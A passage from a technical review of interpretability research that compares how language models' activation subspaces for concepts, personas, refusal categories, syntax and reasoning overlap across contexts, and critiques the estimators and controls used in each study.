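| Sharma and colleagues | six, 7 to 70 billion parameters | PCA of differences between refusing and complying | 2 | 0.0002 to 0.0006 |
| *Beyond Language* | five, 1.6 to 8 billion parameters | PCA of concept averages, pooled over all forms | 10 | one subspace only |

Sakata, Nadaf and Sharma report projection overlap. Jain and colleagues show the individual principal angles. *Beyond Language* estimates a single subspace for all forms, so there are no angles between forms to report.

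### Concept hierarchies in separate subspaces

Sakata and colleagues studied chains such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia in five domains: places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. For each domain and level, they used a matrix W to approximate how the model gets from a child concept to its parent. In Llama-3.1-8B, W maps the child's activation at layer 12 to the parent's at layer 21. W is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the parent's activation with respect to the child's, averaged over eight examples. Its leading right singular vectors are the input directions that most affect the parent's representation, so they span a read-out subspace.

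These subspaces consistently overlap less across domains than within one. Interventions were also less effective across domains. Within a domain, adding one parent's direction and subtracting another's made Llama-3.1-8B prefer the new parent in 35 to 67 per cent of cases. With a matrix W from another domain, the success rate dropped sharply, and for some pairs of domains the intervention almost never worked. Classification accuracy fell much less across domains, because a classifier only needs to score the right parent slightly higher than the others, while an intervention has to change the information the model uses.

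The high rank could make the domains look more different than they are. Sakata and colleagues chose rank 160 for Llama-3.1-8B because it gave the best combination of classification and intervention scores, but projection overlap gives all 160 directions equal weight. If two domains shared the 20 strongest directions and were otherwise unrelated, their overlap would be about 0.16, compared with 0.04 by chance. Reporting the overlap at several ranks would show whether the domains share their strongest directions.

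Noise is another possible cause, because eight examples may not determine 160 directions reliably. The researchers repeated their experiments with five random samples of examples, so the overlap between samples from one domain would give an estimate of the highest overlap to expect between domains, without any new data. Noise is a less likely explanation for the failed interventions across domains, because the same estimates worked within a domain.

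Sakata and colleagues also argue that the separate subspaces have similar internal geometry. They used persistent homology, which grows a ball around each point and records the sizes at which clusters merge and loops appear or close. Rotating the points doesn't change these records, and comparing them doesn't require matching points between domains. The distance between records averaged 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary text, such as film reviews.

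This comparison is weaker than it looks because the two groups were processed differently. The concept vectors for hierarchical domains are averages transformed by a low-rank inverse of W and scaled to length 1, so no two are more than 2 apart. The nouns were unprocessed activations, which can be much further apart. Unless the method rescaled the point clouds, some of the gap reflects their size rather than their shape. Processing the nouns in the same way, or shuffling which child belongs to which parent, would be a better control.

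The evidence that the subspaces differ is therefore stronger than the evidence that their geometry matches. If both claims hold, the study resembles context B in the seasons example.

### A shared first direction and diverging others

Other studies find that contexts share their leading direction but differ in the rest. Jain and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B 948 situations with social pressure to agree, each with a neutral system prompt and with three personas, one that agrees out of warmth, one to win approval and one to avoid conflict. Activations depend almost entirely on the situation, so two personas have a cosine of about 0.99 on the same situation. The researchers therefore subtracted the neutral activation for each situation and ran PCA on the differences for each persona.

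At layer 18, the leading directions of all three personas are nearly parallel. Most of the variance in the differences lies in directions that are 26 to 41 degrees apart (cosines of 0.90 to 0.75), and almost no directions are perpendicular. The warmth and conflict-avoidance personas are the most aligned pair, and the approval and conflict-avoidance personas are the least aligned.

The personas form the most clearly separated clusters at layer 18, but deleting a persona's subspace has the greatest effect at layer 22 for warmth and layer 26 for conflict avoidance. The angles at layer 18 may therefore differ from those at the layers where the subspaces most affect the output.

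The estimator could create part of the shared direction. Both sets of differences subtract the same neutral activation, so any random variation in that activation appears in both. If the neutral and persona activations have independent noise of equal variance, the noise in the two differences has a correlation of 0.5 even when the personas have nothing in common. Using activations from a differently worded neutral prompt for each persona would reduce this effect.

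The prompts also share content by design, because all three personas include a willingness to accommodate others. A persona unrelated to agreement, such as one that speaks formally, would be a useful control. If its leading direction were also parallel to the others, the shared direction would reflect following a persona rather than sycophancy.

When Jain and colleagues induced the three modes with situations alone, without personas, a probe identified the mode with 96.7 per cent accuracy at layer 18. Probes transferred poorly between prompts with and without personas, but after the researchers removed an average offset, accuracy reached 81.7 per cent at layer 22. The activations for the two kinds of prompt therefore differ partly in location, which principal angles between centred subspaces don't measure.

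Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in five categories of refused request. At rank 2, most pairs of categories overlapped strongly in the original activations. After they removed two directions related to the choice between refusing and complying, the overlap ranged from low to high depending on the pair. Removing a different number of directions changed the size of the overlaps, but the ranking of the pairs stayed broadly the same.

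Removing any direction that all the categories share would lower the overlap, whether or not it had to do with refusal. Removing shared directions that don't correlate with the decision would test this. Also, once the shared directions are gone, PCA fills the two places with components that previously ranked lower, so the overlaps before and after removal compare different directions. Sampling noise is less of a concern, since the subspaces were stable when the researchers resampled the prompts and overlapped far more than random ones.

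The persona subspaces that Nadaf extracted from Qwen2.5-14B also overlap only partly across subject areas. He had the model read the same response twice, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a cautious speaker, and averaged the difference over the response. He kept rank 4 for every subject area, so differences in rank can't explain differences in overlap between pairs of areas. The six pairs had overlaps from 0.479 to 0.545, so the mean of 0.513 doesn't depend on one unusually close pair.

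An overlap of 0.51 could mean that two areas share two directions and are nearly perpendicular in the other two, or that all four principal angles are about 44 degrees. The individual angles would distinguish these cases. Nadaf also reports that a joint rank-8 subspace captures 89 to 94 per cent of each area's subspace. This adds little to the pairwise overlaps, which alone would imply about 86 per cent if all the angles were equal and the areas were arranged symmetrically. If the four rank-4 subspaces were perpendicular to each other, a joint rank-8 subspace would capture half of each on average.

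High overlap between areas is not specific to persona. Nadaf estimated subspaces for writing style in the same way, and they overlapped by 0.801 between areas, more than the persona subspaces did. A permutation test didn't show greater sharing for persona. He explains that a contrast between formal and casual writing naturally looks similar in medicine and in code.

A split-half ceiling would help to interpret the remaining difference between areas. The 12 pairs of descriptions in each contrast could be divided into two sets of six, and a subspace estimated from each set. If the two estimates from the same area overlapped by only 0.55, almost all of the subspace would be shared between areas, whereas an overlap of 0.95 would mean that each area has reproducible directions of its own.

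Sampling noise can make two identical subspaces appear to share only their first direction. Suppose two contexts share a plane in 3,584 dimensions, with one direction of strength 100 and one of strength 5 in the spiked covariance model. If a researcher estimates the plane from 948 independent activations in each context, the expected principal angles between the two estimates are about 16 and 61 degrees. The weak direction then looks different across contexts even though it is the same. To rule this out, a study needs to compare each angle between contexts with the corresponding angle between two halves of one context.

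### Syntax across languages

Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, trained structural probes on several languages. A structural probe is a linear map fitted so that, after mapping, the squared distance between two words' activations matches the number of steps between them in the sentence's syntax tree. The probes found syntax trees in languages other than English, and probes trained on one language also worked on others. They concluded that the languages approximately share a syntactic subspace.

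Transferring a structural probe to another language tests both the subspace and the distances within it. Successful transfer doesn't show that the languages have the same best subspace, because the model could encode a language's syntax redundantly, as BERT does with gender.

Later work has distinguished several kinds of sharing. Chang, Tu and Bergen's study of XLM-R, mentioned in the previous section, examines directions that separate languages, so it describes differences in where each language's representations lie.

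*Beyond Language* cites patching experiments by Dumas and colleagues (2025) showing that models encode a word's meaning and the output language at different layers. It also cites Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), who found that Gemma 2B uses very similar circuits for subject–verb agreement in English and Spanish. These results concern when and how a model processes a concept, and they can hold whether or not the principal angles are small.

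### Reasoning in six surface forms

*Beyond Language* extends the question from natural languages to code and mathematics. Its test set has 18 reasoning concepts, such as inferring Q from P and "if P then Q". Each appears in three versions and six forms: English, Chinese and French prose, Python code, mathematical notation and structured steps. The study averages the last-token activations for each concept over all forms and versions, then keeps the top ten principal components of the 18 averages.

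In the full activation space, the form of a text affects distances much more than its concept does. The correlation between measured distances and those predicted from form is 0.43 to 0.53, compared with 0.10 to 0.20 for concept. Inside the ten-dimensional subspace, the correlation for concept rises to 0.32 to 0.37, and the correlation for form falls to 0.12 or less. A classifier trained on one form and tested on another is right 53 to 72 per cent of the time, compared with 5.6 per cent by chance.

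Part of this improvement comes from the estimator, because averaging over forms cancels differences between forms and PCA then selects directions that separate the same concepts. The study partly addresses this by estimating the subspace from nine concepts and testing on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine was 29 to 36 per cent in the three models tabulated, still above the 11 per cent expected from guessing.

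More basically, pooling the forms can make perpendicular copies of a concept look like a shared subspace. Suppose English represents a concept's value as x along one direction, and Python represents it as x along a perpendicular direction. The average over both forms lies along the diagonal between the two directions, so PCA returns the diagonal. Both forms have the same projection on it, x/√2, so a classifier trained on one form's projections works perfectly on the other's.

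If six forms occupied perpendicular subspaces, the pooled subspace would capture only a sixth of each form's variance between concepts, compared with nearly all of it if the forms shared one subspace. Measuring this fraction, or estimating a subspace for each form and computing the principal angles between them, would show whether the forms share a subspace or have the same geometry in different subspaces.

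The patching results don't settle this either. The study copied the ten-dimensional part of an activation from one form of a concept to another form of the same concept, then counted how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same:

| Part replaced | Tokens unchanged |
|---|---|
| Ten random dimensions | about 99% |
| Ten-dimensional concept subspace | 90 to 96% |
| Top ten principal components of all activations | 60 to 74% |
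| Whole activation | 44 to 56% |

The score can't distinguish a shared subspace from an irrelevant one, because in both cases the tokens should stay the same. *Beyond Language* argues that the subspace matters because deleting it changes the model's predictions, but that doesn't show that the forms use it in the same way. A more direct test would be to copy between different concepts and predict the new answer, as Feucht and colleagues did with sums. The reported uncertainty also needs checking, because in all five models the score for the concept subspace lies above its own 95 per cent confidence interval. For Mistral-7B, the score is 0.955 and the interval is 0.91 to 0.94.

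Replacing the whole activation left 65 to 73 per cent of the top tokens unchanged when going from English to mathematics, 27 to 50 per cent from English to Chinese, and 16 to 22 per cent from English to Python. The study attributes the gap to the difference between describing a piece of reasoning and carrying it out as a procedure. But it takes the measurement at the end of each text, and what usually follows a function differs from what follows a sentence. The gap might therefore reflect expected next tokens more than the representation of the concept.

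The study also compares the ten-dimensional subspaces of different models, which can only be compared by their geometry because separate models don't share coordinates. The mean canonical correlation ranges from 0.79 to 0.92 across the ten pairs of models. If the 324 texts vary independently, the formula for random subspaces gives a mean of 0.15 by chance for two unrelated ten-dimensional subspaces. If the activations varied only between the 18 concepts, they would span 17 dimensions and the chance value would be about 0.70. The true baseline lies between these values and could be estimated by shuffling the concept labels for one model.

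Distances between the 18 concept averages don't have this problem, and they correlate at 0.77 to 0.93 across models. But the concepts come from five areas, such as arithmetic and spatial reasoning, that use different vocabularies, so the agreement could come just from which words appear. Comparing these distances with those between simple averages of word embeddings would show how much of the agreement vocabulary explains.
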